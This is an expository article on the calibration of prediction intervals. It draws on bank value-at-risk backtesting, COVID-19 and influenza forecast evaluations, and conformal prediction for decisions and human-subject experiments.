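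Neither the Basel count nor Kupiec's test depends on the order of the days. Suppose a bank has three exceptions in 250 days. Kupiec's statistic is 0.09, far below 3.84, whether the exceptions fall in March, July and November or on three consecutive days. In the second case, anyone who saw the first exception had good reason to distrust the next day's interval.

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most of the literature tested only the average. He required coverage to be right given everything known when the forecast was made. This is conditional coverage again, with the past as the feature. His test checks one part of it, whether an exception today makes one tomorrow more likely. For three consecutive exceptions in the middle of the series, the 249 pairs of neighbouring days are:

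| | No exception the next day | Exception the next day |
|---|---|---|
| After a day without an exception | 245 | 1 |
| After an exception | 1 | 2 |

The observed miss rate is 1/246 after an ordinary day and 2/3 after an exception. If the two rates were really equal, the best estimate would be 3/249 for both. The test compares the probability of the record under one shared rate with its probability under two separate rates:

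−2 ln { [(246/249)²⁴⁶ × (3/249)³] / [(245/246)²⁴⁵ × (1/246) × (1/3) × (2/3)²] } ≈ 15.7.

The cut-off is again 3.84, so the bank passes the test of average coverage but clearly fails the test of independence. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of both properties, with a cut-off of 5.99, and the bank fails that test too.

The cut-offs are only approximate with so few exceptions. The test also measures dependence only between one day and the next, so three exceptions on alternate days give the same statistic, 0.07, as three exceptions months apart.

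The Basel rule has no test of independence, although it allows banks to run other tests of their own.

### Banks before and during the financial crisis

O’Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, obtained the daily VaR and trading results of five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis, whose start they date to June 2007. The nominal exception rate is 1 per cent:

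| Bank | VaR exceptions before the crisis | VaR exceptions during the crisis | Exceptions of a simple volatility model during the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 per cent | 4.0 per cent | 3.3 per cent |
| 2 | none | 10.0 per cent | 3.4 per cent |
| 3 | 0.1 per cent | 3.4 per cent | 3.1 per cent |
| 4 | none | 5.1 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
| 5 | none | 2.7 per cent | 3.1 per cent |

Over the whole period, the exception rate at four of the five banks was statistically compatible with 1 per cent. The exceptions were not independent at any of the five, because nearly all of them fell in the crisis. The averages were about right because intervals that were wider than needed in the quiet years made up for intervals that were too narrow in the crisis, just as the clinic's wide intervals for routine patients made up for its narrow ones for high-risk patients.

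UBS is an extreme example. It had 16 exceptions in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. Exceptions occurred on about one trading day in four that quarter, but on only about 0.7 per cent of trading days over the whole nine years or so, a rate that would pass Kupiec's test.

Independence did not fail at every bank during the crisis. Bank 2 had exceptions on one day in ten, but O'Brien and Szerszen found no significant sign that one exception made the next more likely, either with Christoffersen's test or with one based on the number of days between exceptions. The same was true of bank 3 at the 5 per cent level. At these two banks, the clustering in the full record may come mostly from the difference between the calm years and the crisis. A test of independence run only on crisis data could therefore miss a problem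 that a simple count of exceptions would reveal.

The main cause seems to be that VaR changed too slowly. The banks calculated it from one to five years of market data that were about a month old on average. During the crisis, swings lasting less than three months accounted for 80 to 98 per cent of the variation in the size of daily profits and losses, but only 10 to 22 per cent of the variation in VaR.

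The GARCH volatility model in the last column reacts faster. It forecasts tomorrow's variance as a constant plus a multiple of today's variance plus a multiple of today's squared surprise, so a large loss widens the next day's interval. Applied to each bank's past trading results, it gave exception rates of 0.7 to 1.1 per cent before the crisis, and exceptions failed the independence test at only one bank during the crisis. But losses in the crisis still fell outside its intervals two to three times too often. The model also doesn't use data on a bank's positions, so a trader can't use it to decide what to sell.

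The exception rate before the crisis was low partly because the trading results included fees and interest, which are usually positive, while VaR covered only changes in the value of positions. A loss on positions therefore had to exceed VaR by more than that day's fees and interest to count as an exception. This income should also have lowered the count during the crisis, so the crisis figures probably understate how often VaR was too low.

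An exception count also leaves out the size of each miss. At bank 2 during the crisis, losses on exception days exceeded VaR by 3.4 times the average VaR, and the worst loss exceeded it by 38 times that average.

Other banks show a similar pattern. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, studied seven large international banks and found that VaR was too high before and after the crisis, with mixed results during it. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, found that US banks overstated VaR again after the crisis.

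### The first quarter of 2020

The next severe test was the COVID-19 market crash. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports 57 exceptions at nine large US banks in the first quarter of 2020, or 6.3 per bank. A correct model would have averaged about 0.6 per bank over the quarter's 62 trading days. Coverage was therefore about 90 per cent instead of 99.

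To find out whether the models or the market were to blame, the researchers applied standard models to a simple portfolio of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds over the same quarter:

| Model | Exceptions |
|---|---|
| GARCH, updated daily | 6 |
| GARCH, settings from 2019 | 9 |
| GARCH, settings from 2019 and week-old data | 11 |
| Historical simulation | 9 |
| Historical simulation with week-old data | 9 |
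| Average of the nine banks, own portfolios | 6.3 |

Since the banks did about as well as the best of these models, Abboud and colleagues conclude that unusual markets caused most of the exceptions. The comparison shows that an ordinary alternative wouldn't have prevented them, but it is weaker evidence that the banks' models were sound. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that banks tend to set VaR too high in normal times. A bank that enters a crash this way will have fewer exceptions than a model that starts at the right level, so the bank's model could react more slowly and still have the same number of exceptions. Abboud and colleagues also cite evidence that VaR at individual trading desks was slow to reflect new information.

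The paper also argues that the market itself changed, citing a rise in the GARCH coefficient on the latest surprise from 0.29 to 0.39 during March. But the standard errors of the two estimates are 0.07 and 0.11, so chance could explain the increase.

The exceptions would have raised the banks' capital requirements by $3.3 billion, at a time when regulators wanted them to keep lending. US regulators first froze the multipliers at their end-of-2019 level, and later excluded all exceptions between 6 and 27 March 2020 from the count. There was a case for this as bank policy, because a requirement that rises during a crash can make the crash worse. But the exclusion removes the days when the intervals did worst, so anyone who uses the official count to measure coverage has to add those exceptions back.

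*Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*, a trade press article, reports that about three dozen US banks together had between 10 and 30 exceptions per quarter from late 2021 to early 2023, after never more than seven in the preceding quarters. With exactly 99 per cent coverage, 36 banks would together have about 22 exceptions a quarter. As a group, the banks' VaR was therefore roughly right in the turbulent quarters and too high in the calm ones. The article describes some of the models as "found wanting", which the total doesn't show, although it can't rule out serious failures at one or two banks.

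### COVID-19 forecasts when the trend turned

In April 2020, research groups began sending weekly forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public archive run with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Hub combined them into an ensemble forecast by taking the median of the submitted values at each quantile, and the CDC published the ensemble.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models that forecast deaths one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks and 50 states. The ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained the reported number 90 per cent of the time. Coverage was 79 per cent for the median model and 31 per cent for the worst. A deliberately naive model, which predicted no change and based its interval widths on past weekly changes, had 88 per cent coverage, higher than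 all but three of the other models. Its forecasts were much less accurate than the ensemble's, so its good coverage came from wide intervals.

The ensemble's 90 per cent coverage was also an average over better and worse periods. Coverage fell below 80 per cent in some of the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, including those in North Dakota and Florida. It was at least 95 per cent in Louisiana and Michigan, but the intervals there were very wide. The forecasts were generally too low when deaths were rising and too high when deaths were falling.

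Forecasts of cases did worse. New cases give early warning of deaths, but nothing in routine surveillance gives comparable warning of new cases. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts for counties, states and the whole country. Coverage of the 95 per cent intervals dropped below 50 per cent as cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, the ensemble's coverage was below 50 per cent even one week ahead. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the reported number fell outside the interval in most places at every horizon.

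Lopez and colleagues labelled each week as rising, peak, falling or trough from cases reported later, so no forecaster could have known the label in advance. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have lower coverage in weeks chosen because cases surged, as with any grouping by outcome. This can't explain all of the low coverage, because nearly all teams also had too little coverage over the full period. Cramer and colleagues add that judging forecasts only at turning points would reward a model that predicts a turn every week.

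The other difficulty is that misses cluster. When a new variant spreads across the country, the intervals for all 50 states can miss for the same reason. Millions of forecasts covering three large waves therefore provide much less independent evidence than they seem to.

Forecasters can also choose when to take part. One team, LNQ-ens1, had the best record in the study, with coverage of at least 90 per cent for counties, states and the nation. But it submitted forecasts for only about two thirds of the period and stopped in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves. Its high coverage may reflect a better method, easier weeks or both.

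It isn't clear from the record why coverage fell. Behaviour, variants and testing all changed during these waves, and most models did not account for changes in behaviour. Cramer and colleagues point out that a forecast may also change what people do, and so change the outcome it is scored against. Late corrections to the data probably don't explain the drop in coverage for the case forecasts, because leaving out the revised weeks hardly changed how the models compared.

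### Influenza forecasts since the pandemic

Recent records are better, but still uneven. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, report on the ensemble that the CDC uses for hospital admissions. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) evaluates real-time forecasts up to 28 days ahead. All the intervals below have a nominal level of 95 per cent:

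| Forecasts of hospital admissions | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Influenza, US states, 2022–23 | 81.2 per cent |
| Influenza, US states, 2023–24 | 92.1 per cent |
| Influenza, US states, 2024–25 | 91.4 per cent |
| Influenza, New Zealand | 99.6 per cent |
| RSV (a respiratory virus), New Zealand | 98.2 per cent |

The New Zealand intervals were too wide, so live forecasts don't always have too little coverage. The US figures leave out at least the first six weeks of forecasts in each season, because Frutos and colleagues needed those weeks to train the alternative ensembles they compared. In 2022–23, influenza arrived unusually early, so much of the rise was over before scoring began. Coverage in the omitted weeks could have been higher or lower.

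In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) assessed two-week forecasts that the UK Health Security Agency supplied to hospital managers and officials, and judged them to be well calibrated. For influenza, the forecasts issued at the time scored better on national admission numbers than combinations of three models tried out afterwards, but 22 per cent worse on average on whether admissions would rise, fall or stay stable.

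Part of the undercoverage comes from how forecasters combine models. Suppose one model's 95 per cent interval is 90 to 110 admissions and another's is 190 to 210. Taking the median of each endpoint gives 140 to 160, a range that is very improbable under both models. Averaging the two models' probabilities instead gives an interval of roughly 90 to 210, which reflects their disagreement. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* compares the two approaches on the same US influenza forecasts over two seasons. The 95 per cent intervals covered 81 per cent of outcomes with medians and 96 per cent with averaged probabilities.

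The wider intervals scored better on the forecasters' usual measure, the weighted interval score, which adds the width of each interval to a penalty for misses. For a 95 per cent interval, an outcome one admission outside the interval adds as much to the score as 40 admissions of extra width. Lower scores are better, and the averaged probabilities scored 34.4, compared with 37.7 for the medians. In this case, forecasters could have corrected much of the shortfall without a better model of influenza.

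### Conformal intervals on election night

*The Washington Post*'s election-night model uses conformal prediction to put intervals around the results of counties that haven't reported, based on its errors in counties that have. The counties that report early are not a random sample. Suppose they are mostly rural and the model's errors are spread twice as widely in urban counties. If the errors are normally distributed, 90 per cent intervals calibrated on the rural counties would cover only about 59 per cent of the urban results. Likelihood-ratio weights can help if some early counties resemble the late ones, but they can't correct for a swing among urban voters that doesn't appear in the counties already counted.

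A live record of such a model would also build up slowly, because presidential elections add only one night to it every four years. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, but a national surprise affects many of them on the same night, so coverage across all the counties in one election is weak evidence of coverage in the next.

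## From coverage to the risk of a decision

Decision risk is the probability of a bad result, or the expected loss, in the circumstances where someone makes the decision. It depends partly on coverage, but also on how people use the interval and how much harm each kind of error does. A newspaper suffers little harm when an election-night interval misses the result, but a clinic uses its intervals to choose treatments. Intervals with exactly 90 per cent coverage for every patient can still lead to bad decisions.

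### Equal coverage, unequal harm

In this example, 1,000 patients have the same profile. The model predicts that a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure by 12.5 mmHg, and the true falls are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 5.6 mmHg. Any fall below 5 mmHg is too small. If the whole prediction interval is at or above 5 mmHg, the doctor prescribes the drug alone. Otherwise the doctor adds a second drug, which makes the fall large enough for every patient but has side effects.

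The clinic can choose between two interval rules. One extends 7.5 mmHg below the prediction and 13 above it, and the other extends 13 below and 7.5 above. The last two columns give the total harm for the 1,000 patients. Both count the second drug's side effects as 1 per patient, but one counts an insufficient fall as 30 and the other as 5.

| Interval | Falls below it | Falls above it | Treatment | Harm (insufficient fall = 30) | Harm (insufficient fall = 5) |
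|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 25.5 mmHg | 9 per cent | 1 per cent | Drug alone | 2,700 | 450 |
| −0.5 to 20 mmHg | 1 per cent | 9 per cent | Both drugs | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both intervals have 90 per cent coverage and the same width, so none of the diagnostics for conditional coverage would rank one above the other. Using the first does more harm if an insufficient fall is more than about 11 times as bad as the side effects, and less harm otherwise.

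The size of each miss also matters, as it did for the banks' trading losses. If the model's errors are normal, outcomes outside an interval of plus or minus 9.2 mmHg miss it by 2.3 mmHg on average. A t distribution with three degrees of freedom has more extreme values. If the errors follow that distribution, scaled so that the same interval still has 90 per cent coverage, the average miss is 6.0 mmHg. About 16 patients in 1,000 then have outcomes more than 10 mmHg outside the interval, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 under the normal distribution.

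### What marginal coverage is worth

If conditional coverage doesn't determine decision risk, neither does marginal coverage, and researchers disagree about how much marginal coverage is worth. In her blog post *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, Jessica Hullman summarises the objections of Ben Recht, a computer scientist, and replies to them. Recht argues that users want coverage for the case in front of them, which no useful method can guarantee without assumptions. He adds that acting on an interval often changes the population, and that the guarantees apply to coverage but not to width. For example, a method can guarantee 95 per cent coverage with only two data points, but the rule for split conformal prediction would give an infinite interval.

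Theorists accept the first objection. Barber and colleagues write that marginal coverage is not sufficient for many practical applications. But some advocates describe the guarantee as if it were about individuals. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a 95 per cent set containing diseases B and D by saying that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". The blood-pressure patient made the same mistake when she read an average as her own probability. Hullman, in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, found it in a medical commentary that recommended conformal prediction for "personalized measures of uncertainty".

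Defenders reply that the guarantee is easy to obtain and assumes little. An earlier post on the same blog, *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, quotes Angelopoulos and Bates as saying that coverage holds "no matter what (possibly incorrect) model is used". Hullman also objects to critics who judge the whole field by its simplest method. Class-wise calibration, group-wise calibration and the guarantee Duchi proved for a single calibration sample each answer part of the complaint, but none of them helps a patient whose group nobody has specified.

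Cotton (2026), in *Marginally Useful*, accepts the coverage guarantee but proves that it usually comes with a loss that no amount of data or tuning can remove. The loss arises because most applications pool the errors of all calibration cases and use them for every new case. At the clinic, for example, the pooled errors describe neither routine nor high-risk patients. Cotton measures the loss with the logarithmic score, which is better the more probability a forecast gave to what happened.

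How useful an average is depends on who is deciding. A commenter on Hullman's medical post, who forecasts individual health insurance claims, reports good coverage even through the COVID-19 pandemic but gives no figures. The same commenter doubts that a patient considering an invasive test should care about coverage over a population. The psychologist Paul Meehl found that statistical rules predict better than clinicians. Recht (2025) similarly points out in *The Actuary’s Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that individual predictions and decisions are judged only on average in this comparison.

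The same difficulty arises in criminal justice. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) criticises the usual accuracy figures as aggregates that are at best an indirect guide to the forecast for a particular offender. It proposes conformal prediction as an alternative, but a marginal coverage guarantee is also an aggregate.

Recht's remaining objection is that correct intervals hardly matter if people can fix a bad decision later. This is a good argument when a doctor can measure a patient's blood pressure a month later and change the drug, but a poor one for an irreversible operation. The statistician Andrew Gelman, commenting on Hullman's first post, similarly distinguishes a series of small decisions from one big decision with little room to adapt. Hullman replies that a set of diagnoses may prompt a hurried doctor to consider one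 that a single prediction would have left out.

### Choosing an action from a prediction set

With a calibrated probability, the choice is simple: take the action with the best expected result. Hullman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, compare this with prediction sets and conclude that the best way to use a set is not well defined. Suppose an emergency department sees patients whose chest pain comes from either heartburn or a heart attack, and values the possible results on a scale from 0 to 100:

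| Action | Heartburn | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Send home | 100 | 0 |
| Admit | 95 | 80 |

Admitting a patient has the better expected result if the probability of a heart attack is above about 6 per cent. A 90 per cent set that lists both heart attack and heartburn doesn't show whether the probability is above that threshold. A set that lists only heartburn doesn't either, because it can leave out a heart attack with a probability of 8 per cent.

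*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) shows that sets suit a risk-averse decision maker, who wants a value that the result will reach with a probability of at least 90 per cent. This is the value at risk that banks use, applied to the value of results. The best rule for this aim is to choose the action whose worst result, among the outcomes in the set, is best. If the set lists both diagnoses, the worst result is 0 for sending the patient home and 80 for admitting her, so the doctor admits her. If it lists only heartburn, the doctor sends her home.

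Kiyani and colleagues prove that this "max–min" rule does best in the least favourable population when the decision maker knows only the marginal coverage. They also prove that, with well-designed sets, the rule achieves the same guaranteed value, on average, as the best policy of somebody who knows the whole distribution.

The best sets for this purpose can have uneven coverage by design, because the permitted misses go wherever they most increase the average guaranteed value. Suppose 800 patients each have a 2 per cent probability of a heart attack and 200 have a 30 per cent probability. If the department sends everybody home, 924 of the 1,000 get the best possible result of 100. This policy is optimal because it meets the 90 per cent requirement with the highest possible guaranteed value. Yet 60 of the 200 high-risk patients have a heart attack and don't get treatment. Admitting those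 200 would raise the average result from 92.4 to 96.5.

The theory extends to guarantees for groups named in advance. If the 90 per cent requirement also applied within the high-risk group, the department would admit all 200. Kiyani and colleagues' practical algorithm, risk-averse calibration, works with any prediction model and a finite calibration sample, but its basic guarantee again holds only on average over patients.

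Another aim can lead to a different decision from the same set. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) considers the expected loss under the worst distribution consistent with coverage. If a patient's set lists only heartburn and has at least 90 per cent coverage for her, the probability of a heart attack could be as high as 10 per cent. In that worst case, the expected result is 90 if the doctor sends her home and 93.5 if the doctor admits her, so the doctor should admit her. Under the max–min rule, which ignores outcomes outside the set, the doctor would send her home.

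### Controlling an expected loss

Conformal risk control, which Kiyani and colleagues credit to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022), replaces the miss rate with a loss that the user chooses. The loss must have a known maximum B, and it must never increase when the intervals get wider. With n calibration cases, the clinic chooses the narrowest intervals for which

(total loss on the calibration cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ target.

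Under exchangeability, the expected loss for a new patient is then at most the target. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the method reduces to split conformal prediction.

Suppose the loss is instead the distance in mmHg between the outcome and the interval, up to a maximum of 20, and the clinic wants an average loss of at most 1.5. The total loss for the 19 calibration patients from the first example can then be at most 10, because (10 + 20)/20 = 1.5. A half-width of 7.0 mmHg is enough, because the three largest errors, 7.7, 9.2 and 14.0, then contribute 0.7, 2.2 and 7.0, which add up to 9.9.

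This method accounts for the size of each miss, but it still bounds only the average loss. With the earlier half-width of 9.2 mmHg, the average loss at the clinic with routine and high-risk patients is about 0.4 mmHg, but it is 0.1 mmHg for routine patients and more than 3 mmHg for high-risk patients. Kiyani and colleagues also point out that work on risk control often does not specify which action to take based on the sets.

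*Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* adjusts the forecasts so that users can estimate beforehand the loss from any decision that depends on a cut-off, like the clinic's 5 mmHg. In tests on hospital scheduling and resource allocation, the adjustment improved these estimates without making the decisions worse.

Most conformal methods for decisions assume that the decisions don't affect the data, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes. When the outcome depends on the treatment, a randomised trial can help. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) uses the patients whose random treatment happens to match the one that the policy would have chosen. Suppose 500 patients in a trial get a drug and 500 don't:

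| Trial group | Patients whose treatment matches the policy | Outcomes inside the set | Share of the whole trial group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 300 | 264 | 52.8 per cent |
| No drug | 200 | 190 | 38.0 per cent |

Adding the two shares gives the policy's coverage, about 91 per cent. Using the value of each result in place of the hits gives the policy's average value, which directly measures how good its decisions are.

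### Experiments with people

A person often makes the final choice from a prediction set, so the set's size matters as well as its coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two kinds of user. An expert verifier recognises the right label whenever the set contains it, while a random guesser picks a label from the set at random. If every set has two labels and coverage is 90 per cent, the expert is right 90 per cent of the time and the guesser 45 per cent. With ten labels and 98 per cent coverage, the expert's accuracy rises to 98 per cent, but the guesser's falls to about 10 per cent.

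In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 600 people to see no prediction, the model's top prediction, its top ten predictions, or a 95 per cent prediction set. The top-one and top-ten displays included the model's confidence in each label. Each person labelled 16 photographs, choosing each label from 1,000 categories. Twelve of the photographs were distorted, for example by blur or artificial snow.

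Participants without predictions were right 41 per cent of the time. The three kinds of help raised this to 63, 64 and 66 per cent, with prediction sets slightly ahead. But the sets helped with some photographs and not others:

| Photographs | Average set size | Accuracy with top prediction | With top ten | With prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6 per cent | 64.5 per cent | 74.2 per cent |
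| Distorted, easy | 17 | 89.6 per cent | 85.7 per cent | 79.5 per cent |
| Distorted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9 per cent | 36.3 per cent | 45.1 per cent |
| Distorted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9 per cent | 30.1 per cent | 51.1 per cent |

In the last row, participants who saw no prediction were right 52.2 per cent of the time, so the other displays lowered accuracy and the sets only avoided doing so. For the hard distorted photographs, the sets contained the right label 90 per cent of the time, but participants chose it only about half the time. The estimates in the first row are less certain than the others, and their 95 per cent intervals overlap.

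The experiment provides little evidence about sets whose guarantee has failed, because coverage stayed high on the distorted photographs. Hullman, who took part in the study, explains in a follow-up post that the team would have had to cherry-pick photographs to make coverage fall as far as the accuracy of the top prediction did.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found a more consistent benefit. Their main experiment had 450 participants, with 50 for each combination of three tasks and three kinds of help. The participants saw no prediction, the model's three likeliest labels, or a prediction set with about the same coverage as the three labels. The table gives the gain in accuracy from prediction sets, measured in standard deviations of accuracy between participants:

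| Task | Average set size | Gain over no help | Gain over three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object shown for 0.22 seconds | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Identifying the emotion in an online comment | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Classifying a name in a sentence | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six gains were statistically significant. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1 per cent with prediction sets and 55.4 per cent with three labels. When the researchers repeated this task with sets averaging 2.8 labels, accuracy was 56.9 per cent. Prediction sets didn't consistently make people faster.

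Since coverage was about equal, the advantage over three labels must come from the smaller sets, from the way set size signals uncertainty, or from both, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. The smaller sets may also explain why the results were better than in Zhang and colleagues' study, where participants sometimes had to search through dozens of labels.

Better human accuracy doesn't imply that a person should make the decision. On two of the three tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people who had its help. In the emotion task, the model alone was right 67.2 per cent of the time. The model's help also tended to lower people's accuracy on object categories it recognised poorly.

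### When equal coverage helps groups unequally

Group-wise calibration raises coverage for high-risk patients by giving them wider intervals or larger sets. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects human accuracy in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*. Six hundred participants, 200 for each of three tasks, answered 50 questions each. In each task, a quarter had no help, and the others saw one of three kinds of prediction set with about 90 per cent coverage.

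For each kind of set, the researchers estimated how much it improved the odds of a right answer for each group of people shown in the data. They then divided the largest of these improvements by the smallest, so a ratio of 1 means that every group gained equally.

| Task and groups | Largest difference in average set size, shared threshold | Same, group-wise | Ratio of gains, shared threshold | Same, group-wise |
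|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph, by age | 0.75 labels | 3.16 labels | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography, by gender | 0.03 labels | 0.43 labels | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice, by gender | 0.07 labels | 0.71 labels | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Group-wise calibration made coverage more equal across groups in all three tasks, but it made the gains in accuracy less equal. For photographs of older people, the odds of a right answer were 8 per cent higher than without help when the sets used a shared threshold, and 9 per cent lower when they used group-wise thresholds. Neither change was statistically significant. The researchers had predicted that the gains would become less equal. Chance alone would produce that result in all three tasks about one time in eight, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

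Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues recommend equalising set sizes instead, because the differences in accuracy were much more closely related to set size than to coverage. One of their results counts against this as a general rule. For the third kind of set, designed to have a chosen average size, the average size differed by only 0.01 labels between men's and women's biographies, but the ratio of gains was still 1.34, as high as with group-wise calibration.

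Equal set sizes could also be dangerous in medicine. If high-risk patients are harder to diagnose, giving them sets as small as everyone else's would leave out the right diagnosis more often. A specialist who can recognise the right diagnosis in a long list would lose more from this than a member of the public who has to guess.

### From labelling tasks to high-stakes work

The participants in all three experiments were members of the public rather than specialists doing their own work, and every wrong label counted the same. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a right answer earned 25 cents. A doctor who sends home a patient with a heart attack makes a far worse mistake than one who admits a patient with heartburn, but both mistakes would lower accuracy by the same amount. The participants also got feedback during the task, while a doctor may wait months to learn an outcome or never learn it.

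In a comment on the follow-up post, Hullman calls the photograph task low-stakes and "a little contrived", and says she would rather have studied medical decisions, but that access to physicians is hard to get. The experiments still show that high coverage doesn't ensure accurate human choices, though not how large the effect would be among physicians, or even whether prediction sets would help them.

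In March 2026, *Conformal Policy Control* still cited experiments from 2023 and 2024 as evidence that prediction sets help human decision makers, and it noted a gap between progress on the methods and their practical impact. A trial that measured decision risk would give physicians real or realistic cases, randomise the kind of prediction they see, and weight each wrong decision by the harm it causes.
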